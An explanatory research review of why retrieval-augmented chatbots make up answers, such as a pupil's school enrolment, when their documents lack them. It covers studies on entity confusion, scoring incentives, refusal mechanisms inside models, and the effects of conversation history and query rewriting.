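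Researchers were testing for confusion between entities well before today's chatbots. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one misleading sentence to each Wikipedia paragraph in SQuAD, a collection of questions about such paragraphs. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer, John Elway, was in the paragraph. The added sentence was about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". With that sentence added, a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

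Software drafted each sentence by replacing names and numbers in the question with similar ones, replacing some other words with their opposites, adding a made-up answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. People then corrected the grammar. For each question, the researchers used the version that worsened the model's answer the most.

The added sentence lowered the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36% across sixteen systems. The four systems the researchers studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their failures. The researchers also inspected 100 failures by one system and found a changed entity name in 75 of them. Human readers were much less affected, losing 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random instead of for doing the most damage.

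Training one system on such sentences raised its score on them from about 35% to 70%. The improvement nearly vanished when the researchers changed the made-up answers and moved the sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start. The system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and the made-up answers it saw in training, rather than to check which entity each sentence was about.

Those paragraphs still contained the correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions whose paragraphs don't contain the answer. The crowdworkers who wrote these questions had to refer to entities in the paragraph and make sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 whaling treaty that it doesn't name. The question asks for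 the name of the treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is the name of the Act.

In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 21 were made by swapping an entity, number or date. For example, a sentence gives the sea-level projection from a Third Assessment Report, and the question asks for the one in the fourth. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer a crowdworker had chosen, and so did about half of people's wrong answers to these questions. The best system of the time had an F1 score of 66% on the whole test, compared with 89.5% for people and 49% for a system that refused every question.

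Asha's question resembles these in one way, since the passages contain three plausible answers. But the crowdworkers' questions had to mention entities from the paragraph, and no passage mentions Asha. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) compares SQuAD 2.0 with questions about pictures, such as what colour the horse is when the picture has no horse. According to the paper, SQuAD 2.0 leaves out the equivalent questions about text because they are too easy. They may be easy for a system trained on thousands of unanswerable questions, but the forum bot, as far as the thread shows, had only an instruction in its prompt, and it failed on this kind of question.

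Rajpurkar and colleagues found that questions made by automatically swapping names, numbers and antonyms were much easier for systems than those written by crowdworkers. The best system scored about 90% on a test with the automatic questions and 68% on a test with the crowdworkers' questions, after training on the same kind of question each time. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) later showed that simple swaps of entities and antonyms can still produce useful training questions.

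Other studies change the answer in the passage instead of the entity in the question. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced Germany with Taiwan in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917, to test whether a model would answer from the passage or from memory. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also changes the answer in the passage. In both studies the altered passage states something false about the right entity, so a wrong answer does not show that the model moved a fact from one entity to another.

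*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that store information from earlier conversations, and is a closer match to the school case. The researchers save a short essay about one person and then ask about someone else. For example, one essay mentions that Yuki Tanaka refuses to eat shellfish because she is allergic, and the question is whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. The right reply is that the system has no information about him. Just over half of the 300 questions in this part of the benchmark name the wrong person in this way.

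Garg and colleagues report that the answering model, GPT-5 mini, made few mistakes once the memory system had supplied the right information. This is mildly reassuring about newer models, but the result covers the whole benchmark, which also tests other skills. Noah's question is also probably easier than Asha's. Assuming that Asha is enrolled at a school would make its curriculum apply to her, but no ordinary assumption would make Yuki's allergy apply to Noah.

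Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also have trouble choosing among several plausible entities. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) gives the example of a request to email Alex about a launch when there is more than one Alex. The study ran 60 tasks on five models. Agents that acted directly always picked the right tool but used it on the wrong person, file or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Agents that had to identify the target first made no such mistakes but completed fewer tasks, because they held back when the target was unclear.

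Babu and Indukuri picked tasks with ambiguous or easily confused targets, so ordinary requests should go wrong less often. But Asha's case fits their definition of ambiguity quite well. They call a reference ambiguous if more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has used all the available information. "Asha's school" has three candidates in the knowledge base, and nothing in the prompt narrows them down. They count acting on such a reference as unsafe because the agent has guessed.

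### Does the question invite a guess?

Another explanation is the question's wording. "Which curriculum does Asha Rao follow?" presupposes that Asha exists and follows a curriculum. Because the bot covers a particular list of schools, the question also suggests that she attends one of them. The model may answer as if this were true, making up whatever enrolment it needs to give an answer.

Research on unanswerable questions often treats such assumptions as a separate category. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorts 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by why they have no answer, and one of its categories is "false premise". *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* describes nearly all the types of unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, including entity swaps, as questions with an invalid premise.

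That label is too broad for some of these questions. The question about the Fourth Assessment Report assumes that the report contained a sea-level projection, which may well be true, but the paragraph doesn't give it. Similarly, Asha may attend Lakeview and follow the Cambridge curriculum. The false assumption in her question, if it has one, is that the bot's documents contain the answer. A good reply can point this out without denying anything about Asha, for example by saying that no document mentions her. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, counts pointing out a problem with the question as a valid way to abstain.

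One way to test the presupposition explanation would be to keep the passages fixed and change the question:

- "Which curriculum does Asha Rao follow?"
- "Does Asha Rao follow the Cambridge curriculum?"
- "Do the documents say which school Asha Rao attends?"

The first question presupposes that there is a curriculum. The second allows a plain "no", although that would also be unsupported, and the third asks directly about the missing fact. If presupposition causes the error, the bot should invent an enrolment less often with the third question than with the first. If confusion between entities is the cause, the wording should matter less. The *MemFail* question about Noah Brooks is a yes-or-no question, so a wrong answer to it would be hard to attribute to presupposition.

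Both explanations can apply to the same answer, as with the legal research tool and the fictional Judge Wilgarten. Presupposition could explain why the tool offered an opinion at all, and the partial match on the name "Luther" could explain why it chose *Luther v. Locke*.

In the forum case, the wording of the question can't have been the whole cause. The developer reported that the bot declined to answer once the earlier turns of the conversation were removed, even though the question contained the same assumptions. The list of schools was presumably the same too, which is also evidence against binding as a full explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because removing the earlier turns may also have changed the search query and therefore the passages retrieved.

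## Why does the model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A model that finds no link between Asha and any school could reply that the documents do not mention her. Models often guess instead, partly because many of the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Another reason, according to research on models' internals, is that the signals that favour a refusal can be too weak to stop an answer.

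### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam in which a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Adding a search step does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still the only way to score when the search fails.

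Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

A refusal scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if this is at least 0. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *k*) ≥ *k*, or

*p* ≥ *k* / (*k* + 1)

If Asha attends one of the three listed schools and each is equally likely, a guess at her curriculum has a one in three chance of being right.

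| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is at least | Expected score for guessing Asha's curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | −2.33 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the best policy is to guess every time. The guess about Asha stops being worthwhile once a wrong answer loses more than half a point. Do Rosario and colleagues chose a penalty of *k* = 4 for their test of commercial products because they wanted to reward a product for answering only when it was at least 80% confident.

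A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how accuracy scores can make a safer system look worse. The team asked four leading models of late 2025 more than 4,000 factual questions without giving them any documents. They then added a simple safeguard: the model answered each question twice and refused if the answers disagreed. With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But under scoring that deducted one point for each wrong answer, the model's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

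The same study found that telling a model the scoring rule made it somewhat more careful. GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative average scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. This may help explain why the forum developer's instruction failed, since an instruction can make a model refuse more often but still not often enough.

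The arithmetic holds for any model, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scoring has influenced a particular one. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so rewarding guesses affects the finished model. They did not test this by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The incentive also depends on the test's questions. SQuAD 2.0, for example, gives credit for refusing to answer when the paragraph lacks the answer.

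Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce plausible falsehoods before anyone grades them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. This result applies only to what a model recalls from training, so it can explain why a model can invent a curriculum for a stranger, but not why it picks one from the passages.

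### The margin between answering and refusing

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside models at the point just before they begin a reply. At that point a model has given every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The researchers picked out 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and treated all the others as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin:

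Δ = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any refusing token

A positive margin Δ means that the model is more likely to begin with its top answering token than with its top refusing token. The answering token is *e*^Δ times as probable as the refusing token. On one question with no known answer, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so its top answering token was about 26 times as probable as its top refusing token.

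The first token predicts the rest of the reply well. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then switched to saying the model did not know.

The study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, supply passages. MuSiQue's questions require combining several documents, and the researchers make a question unanswerable by removing one of them. The third benchmark, KUQ, supplies no passages, and its questions are about things nobody knows, such as future events. MuSiQue is the closest to Asha's case, where the documents give each school's curriculum but not her enrolment.

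The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 means the margin is no better than chance at telling the two apart, and 1 means it always succeeds. The mean across models and benchmarks was 0.811, and every combination of model and benchmark was above 0.5.

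Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma model. So the models had some information about whether a question was answerable, but often not enough to produce a refusal.

### Early pushes and late corrections

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each made up of several components. The components add their outputs to a running total, and the model calculates the logits from that total at the end. The margin can therefore be split into a contribution from each component, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours refusing.

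The team attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component to find the ones that matter most. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate to open in one run and to close in another. Components whose gates resisted the push formed what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit. In the median model, the circuit contained 5.2% of all components.

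The researchers sorted these components into "commitment-promoting" ones, which push the model towards answering, and "abstention-promoting" ones, which push it towards refusing. The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier. On unanswerable questions, the margin in favour of answering typically grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model went on to refuse. When the model refused, the margin then dropped sharply. When it answered, the margin kept rising for longer and then dropped too little to produce a refusal.

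The team then multiplied the output of each group by three:

| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Refusing components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the refusing components reduced unsupported answers to unanswerable questions by about as many percentage points as it increased refusals of answerable ones. The models refused more often but did not get much better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

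Amplifying the answering components by a factor of 1,000 eliminated nearly all over-refusals, but amplifying the refusing components by the same factor still left the models answering about 26% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusing components are too weak to guarantee a refusal. The results at a factor of three are more relevant to ordinary use, because a factor of 1,000 puts a model in a state it would never reach on its own.

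The labels for the two groups are also less clear than they sound. A component's label depends on which kind of question it contributes more to, not on whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. In the researchers' example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards answering both times. Removing either group made the models answer more often overall, so the answering components must do more than push towards an answer. Without them, the margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

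Some answers the study counts as failures are also debatable. According to one SQuAD 2.0 passage, many of the Scottish Labour Party's key figures did not return to parliament after an election. When asked whose key figures did return, a small Ministral model replied that Labour's did not. The benchmark counts only a refusal as correct, but this reply agrees with the passage and corrects the question's false assumption.

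### A better decision from the same signals

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the circuit's contributions whether the model should answer. It made the correct decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than using the margin alone. It also cut over-refusals from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The components therefore contain useful information that is lost when the model adds their contributions together.

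But the averages hide a large difference between the benchmarks. The figures below follow from the accuracy and recall that the researchers report for each one:

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered, before and after | Answerable questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ (no passages) | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (passages) | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue (passages) | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

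Nearly all the benefit on the two benchmarks with passages came from fewer over-refusals. The network barely reduced unsupported answers on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled them on MuSiQue. If a school installed it, its bot might answer more questions about Northfield correctly but invent enrolments just as often, or more often.

The network also improved decisions in two larger open models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by an average of 6.3 points on two other benchmarks. Like the corrections to binding, it requires access to the model's internal state.

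### Does an unfamiliar name lead to a refusal?

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's internal state that indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, from training. By adjusting these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

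The directions came from a base model, one without the further training that turns it into a chatbot. They still affected refusals in the chatbot version, which suggests that the later training used a mechanism the model already had. They also disrupted the parts of the model that normally carry facts about an entity to the place where the model produces its answer.

The AI company Anthropic gave a related account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which the model it studied refuses to answer by default and features that respond to known entities suppress the refusal. A hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact.

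Taken alone, this predicts that the model will correctly decline to answer about Asha. It has never encountered her, so nothing should suppress its default refusal. If it invents an enrolment, something else in the prompt would have to be suppressing that refusal.

The passages could be suppressing the default refusal. A school bot has to answer questions about Northfield Academy, which may be as unfamiliar to the model as Asha is. If unfamiliar names always led to refusals, RAG would be useless for private documents, so relevant passages must be able to override the refusal. Three passages about curricula might also override it for a question about Asha. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the drop in refusals that Joren and colleagues observed when they added passages. Measuring the known-entity signal for Asha's question with and without the school passages would be one way to test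 it.

Models sometimes answer questions about unfamiliar names even when they are given no passages. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Six open models gave an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what such a name meant, compared with 16.2% when asked whether it existed. This supports the idea that models are more likely to answer when a question presupposes that the thing exists.

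The researchers assembled these names from parts of real ones, which may also matter. "Asha" and "Rao" are both common names, so the combination could be familiar to a model that has no information about this pupil. Jung and Gonen did not test that explanation, and the names they used are for concepts, places and events, not private individuals.

Models vary widely in how often they make up an answer when they could say they do not know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify bacteria with made-up species names. The prompt allowed them to answer "NA" if they did not know a species. The share of invented classifications ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 nano is also small, so size alone does not explain the difference. The test supplied no passages, so the results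 do not show how a model would behave with three school curricula in its prompt.

### When a useless passage looks useful

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, examined how passages affect a model's internal state. They gave three open models questions with one passage at a time. The passage was relevant, distracting (on a similar subject but no help with the answer) or random (retrieved for a different question). They then compared the model's state at the end of the prompt with its state when given the question alone.

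Random passages changed the state the most, and larger changes went with more refusals. Distracting passages had a smaller effect. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B on one set of trivia questions, limited to those it could not answer from memory:

| Version of the model | Passage | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Random | 65.4% | 19.0% |
| Base | Distracting | 72.4% | 12.8% |
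| Chatbot | Random | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Chatbot | Distracting | 25.1% | 74.2% |

The chatbot version almost always refused to answer when given a random passage, but gave a wrong answer a quarter of the time when given a distracting one. A passage about school uniforms might therefore be less risky for Asha's question than one about Lakeview's curriculum.

The comparison with the base model also limits the argument about incentives, because the developers' later training made this model refuse far more often despite the way benchmarks are scored. The remaining errors are concentrated in cases where the passage is on the right subject but lacks the answer.

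Distracting passages can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise answer correctly. On questions that the Gemma chatbot had answered correctly without any passage, it gave wrong answers 29.7% of the time when it received a distracting one. This can't happen with Asha's question, because the model couldn't answer it correctly without a passage.

The order in which the models separated the three kinds of passage may help explain these results. In Llama 4, the internal states for random passages became distinct around the middle layers. The states for relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until much later, and even the final layer did not separate them fully. This late separation resembles the late corrections in Nguyen and colleagues' study. By the time a model identifies a passage as unhelpful, other components may already have pushed it strongly towards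 answering. However, the two studies used different models and measured different things, and neither tested this connection.

When Yeh and Li gave the model several passages, at least one was always relevant. The model's state stayed close to what it was with the relevant passage alone, and extra distracting passages reduced accuracy only moderately in most cases. These tests did not cover a case like Asha's, where the question brings up three distracting passages and no relevant one.

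### Causal evidence and conjecture

When researchers changed the internal components that Nguyen and colleagues identified, or the known-entity directions that Ferrando and colleagues found, the model's tendency to refuse also changed. This is causal evidence that both affect refusals in the open models tested. Yeh and Li only observed how internal states varied with different passages, so their results don't show that a change in state causes a refusal.

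Large commercial chatbots may fail for the same reasons, but this is still conjecture. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar circuit in models from five families, including models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, which makes it more likely that other models have one. But they report results for removing or amplifying components only for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments on a commercial model without access to its internals.

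If the forum bot worked similarly, its margin must have favoured answering in the full conversation and refusing once the developer removed the earlier turns. At temperature 0, even a small change in the margin could have turned an invented answer into a refusal.

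## Can earlier turns of the conversation stop the bot from refusing?

The forum developer's bot put the last three exchanges into each prompt, along with the passages for the new question. The bot invented an enrolment when the prompt included those exchanges and refused when it didn't. The prompt did not include the passages used for the earlier replies, so those replies appeared as statements without a source.

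In *Hallucination in retrieval augmented chatbot (RAG)*, the developer suspected that the model took the earlier replies for its own inventions and went on inventing. Another member thought that the replies formed a pattern, which the model continued. There are at least five possible explanations, and they make different predictions:

- Earlier answered questions may act as examples, so that the model answers every question. If so, a history of refusals should not have the same effect.
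- Replies without their passages may make unsupported statements look normal. Putting the passages back should then restore the refusal.
- Earlier turns may supply the missing link. If the conversation was about Northfield, the model may assume that Asha goes there, and the school it names should change with the conversation.
- A longer prompt may weaken the instruction to refuse. Any text of the same length should then do as much harm.
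- Software may use the conversation to rewrite the search query and carry over the wrong entity. The conversation should then have no effect as long as the passages stay the same.

The developer reported that the bot refused with "the same system prompt and content" once the history was gone. If "content" means the retrieved passages, as it does in the bot's prompt, then the passages did not change, and a bad search query was not the cause in this case. The other four explanations remain possible.

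### Multi-turn benchmarks

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns. Annotators wrote the conversations by questioning a live RAG system and correcting its searches and replies as they went. Each model received the earlier questions and corrected replies, the latest question and any passages for that question, much as the forum bot did.

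Scores dropped sharply on unanswerable questions. Two smaller Llama models did better on these than most models, but only because they said "I don't know" too often overall. The researchers never asked the same questions without the conversation history, so we can't tell whether the history caused the drop. In this part of the test, they also gave the models no passages alongside the unanswerable questions, whereas the search for Asha's question returns three curricula.

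Models also did better on first questions than on later ones. The best retriever's top five results contained 89% of the relevant passages for first questions and 47% for later ones. But these were different questions, and the later ones may have been harder in themselves.

*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), the successor benchmark, has 666 conversations and a larger share of questions that the documents can't fully answer. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models often replied "I don't know" when the documents lacked the answer, which no model had done well on the first benchmark. A long conversation therefore doesn't always prevent a refusal.

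All the models did poorly on underspecified questions, such as one about an unnamed fast-food chain. The passages for these questions support several interpretations, and the models tended to assume one and answer. Asha's question is similarly ambiguous, so a good reply might ask which school she attends instead of just refusing.

### The same question after different histories

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether earlier turns affect refusal. The researchers kept the final question the same and made the earlier questions all answerable, all unanswerable or a mixture, in conversations of one to nine turns. GPT-4o-mini, which could search Wikipedia, became less likely to refuse an unanswerable final question when the earlier questions were all answerable or mixed. When they were all unanswerable, its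 refusal rate stayed about the same or rose slightly.

This fits the idea that earlier turns act as examples. Length alone is a poor explanation, because the conversations grew longer in all three conditions. But the model chose its own searches, so the earlier turns may have changed what it searched for. The study also didn't vary whether earlier replies kept their sources, so it doesn't test the forum developer's suspicion.

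The unanswerable histories may not have consisted of refusals, either. In single-question tests, GPT-4o-mini with search refused only 47.6% of unanswerable questions, so if it wrote the earlier replies itself, many of them were probably answers. The final questions also differ from Asha's. They were about things nobody knows yet (who won the 2030 World Cup), rested on a false assumption (how many eggs tigers lay) or left out a detail (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state).

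A bot that refuses at first may still answer later in the conversation. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models clinical questions and presented the possible answers over several turns. Models that had first declined to commit switched to a suggested answer up to 50% of the time, about as often when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right. If a relative responded to the school bot's refusal with "Is it the Cambridge curriculum?", the bot might likewise say yes.

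### Length or content?

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes "context pollution", in which a model's earlier replies introduce errors or habits into later ones. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method and later for code that used another. The model carried over a setting from the first, which caused a bug. An automatic judge found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). In 27 of those 104, the model repeated a false fact from an earlier reply.

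The researchers then took 96 cases from the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 respond again. The judge no longer found pollution in any of them. This is only partial evidence against prompt length as the cause, because a model can't repeat an error from a reply that is no longer there. Refusals would make a better test of length, because a bot could still fail to refuse after unrelated text.

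In one of these new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text". This bears on the forum developer's suspicion because it shows that a model can respond to faulty text in the history as if it had written it. Here, though, the model apologised rather than producing more garbage.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also found in *HalluHard* that models made more unsupported claims in the later turns of three-turn conversations when the task required them to cite sources. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. But in coding conversations the error rate fell even though the prompts also grew longer, so length alone can't explain the pattern. The researchers think the rate fell because coding requests became narrower as the conversation went on.

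### Early guesses and later mistakes

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared how 15 models performed when a user gave complete instructions and when a user revealed the same instructions over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. They attributed much of the loss to models that guessed at missing details, answered too early and did not recover from a wrong guess.

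Such a guess resembles an invented enrolment because in both cases the model fills in something nobody has told it. But by the end of these conversations the user has supplied everything, so the model should answer, whereas in Asha's case it never gets the missing fact.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it occurs because models misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, which also suggests that the models already had the ability.

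Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran a similar experiment with RAG, using 750 questions, ten models and seven search methods. They wrote each question in three forms: the original, a list of conversational clues in one turn, and the same clues over several turns. This separates the effect of the wording from the effect of splitting the question across turns.

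Scores averaged 11.7% lower when a question was spread over several turns than when it was asked in its original form. With ordinary embedding search, the loss came from rewording the question. The score fell by 7.2 points when the question became a list of clues, then recovered by 1.2 points when the clues came one at a time, probably because repeated searches gave the system more chances to find the right passages. Search problems don't explain the whole loss, because the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower when both it and the original question had retrieved every passage they needed. The study included no unanswerable questions, and a conversation in which the model never attempted an answer scored zero.

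Errors can also build up within a single reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. Yet ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the largest model, a claim was 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio was 1.71 among replies that contained both kinds of claim, which excludes topics on which the model got everything wrong.

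This could explain why the forum bot invented an enrolment once it had named a curriculum, but not why it started to answer. The developer reported no errors in the three earlier replies, so the bot may have had no earlier mistake to build on.

### Rewriting the question

The forum member who reported that their bot always refused as instructed did not send the conversation history to the answering model. Their software used the history only to rewrite the latest message as a question that made sense on its own, then sent that question to the model with the retrieved passages.

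Suppose a relative asks the school bot which curriculum Northfield Academy follows, and the bot correctly names the International Baccalaureate. The relative then writes, "And Asha Rao?" A language model could rewrite this message in either of these ways:

| Rewritten question | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Which curriculum does Asha Rao follow?" | The search returns all three school passages, and the bot should refuse |
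| "Which curriculum does Asha Rao follow at Northfield Academy?" | The Northfield passage ranks first, and the question now presupposes her enrolment |

In the second version, the rewriter has invented the enrolment before the answering model receives anything. The answering model can't detect this, because it never receives the conversation. If it replies "the International Baccalaureate", the Northfield passage will seem to support that answer.

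A rule against carrying over school names would not work either, because the second version would be right if the relative had begun by saying that Asha goes to Northfield. The rewriter has to distinguish a school that the user said Asha attends from one that only came up in the conversation.

In *MTRAG-UN*, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages that search returned in its top five results from 39% to 52% for questions that depended on earlier turns, and from 40% to 46% for the others. Katsis and colleagues also tried searching with several turns at once, but this did worse than using only the latest message and often returned the same passages repeatedly.

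Handa and Azad found the opposite with six of their seven search methods. Answers were better when the query included all the user's messages. The kind of conversation may explain the difference. Handa and Azad's simulated users keep adding clues to one question, so earlier messages stay relevant, while the annotators for *MTRAG* moved on to new questions, as does a relative who asks about Northfield and then about Asha.

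None of these figures measures how often a rewrite inserts a wrong entity into an unanswerable question. Both IBM benchmarks measure search only on questions that the documents answer at least in part. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) explains that the search task in a 2026 competition based on *MTRAG* has the same limit. So a rewrite that placed Asha at Northfield would not lower a system's search score.

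*uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition entry that used the full conversation to rewrite each question. The entry came 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the two answering tasks. Its developers attribute these rankings mainly to having no explicit method for handling unanswerable questions.

Developers can also shorten the history instead of removing it. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. For the school bot, though, a summary such as "Northfield follows the International Baccalaureate" would still leave an unsourced answer in the history.

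### A test to tell the explanations apart

None of these studies compares earlier replies with and without their passages. A developer could do so by asking for Asha's curriculum after four different histories, keeping the model, the instructions and the passages for the final question the same:

- no history
- three answered questions about a listed school, without their passages
- three refused questions about other unlisted pupils
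- the same three answered questions, each with the passage that supports the answer

Every explanation predicts a refusal when there is no history. For the other three conditions, "invents" in this table means that the bot makes up an enrolment more often than it does without a history:

| Explanation | Answered | Refused | Answered, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered turns act as examples | Invents | Refuses | Invents |
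| Replies without sources look normal | Invents | Refuses | Refuses |
| Earlier turns supply a school | Invents | Refuses | Invents |
| A longer prompt weakens the instruction | Invents | Invents | Invents |
| The search query carries over an entity | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The developer should pad the history of refusals to the same length as the history of answers, because refusals are usually short. The developer should also vary the school in the answered questions. If the bot places Asha at Northfield after questions about Northfield, and at Lakeview after questions about Lakeview, it is probably taking the school from the history. A second run with live search would show whether the history also leads to worse search queries.

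One pupil's name is not enough for a reliable result. With 200 made-up pupils, a rise in invented enrolments from 10% to 20% would be about 2.8 standard errors, assuming the questions are independent. The test should also include questions that the documents do answer, since a history of refusals might make the bot refuse those too.

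## How often do models and products answer when the answer is missing?

Two rates describe how a chatbot handles missing answers. The missed-refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, and the over-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. A chatbot can bring the first rate to zero by refusing every question, or the second to zero by answering every question, so a low figure for one means little without the other.

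Published missed-refusal rates range from about 4% to 98%. Some of that spread comes from the models and products, but much of it probably comes from the tests. They differ in how the answer came to be missing, what the passages contained instead, and how clearly the instructions explained when to refuse.

### Refusals with and without passages

Joren and colleagues measured how often three leading models of 2024 refused to answer, with and without retrieved passages:

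| Model | Refusals without passages | Refusals with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The team suggests that receiving any passages may make a model more confident, so that it answers when it should refuse. But RAG is meant to cause some of the fall in refusals, since a model that receives the answer should stop refusing. The paper links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. A model has good reason to refuse such questions without passages, and to answer most of them with passages, which were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions.

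It is also unclear which questions the right-hand column covers. The paper's accuracy figures imply that Claude, when it had passages, correctly answered between 51% and 64% of each of the study's three question sets, so it can't have refused 52% of any of them. The column may cover only questions whose passages were insufficient, in which case the two columns may not describe the same questions. I would not rely on the size of these drops.

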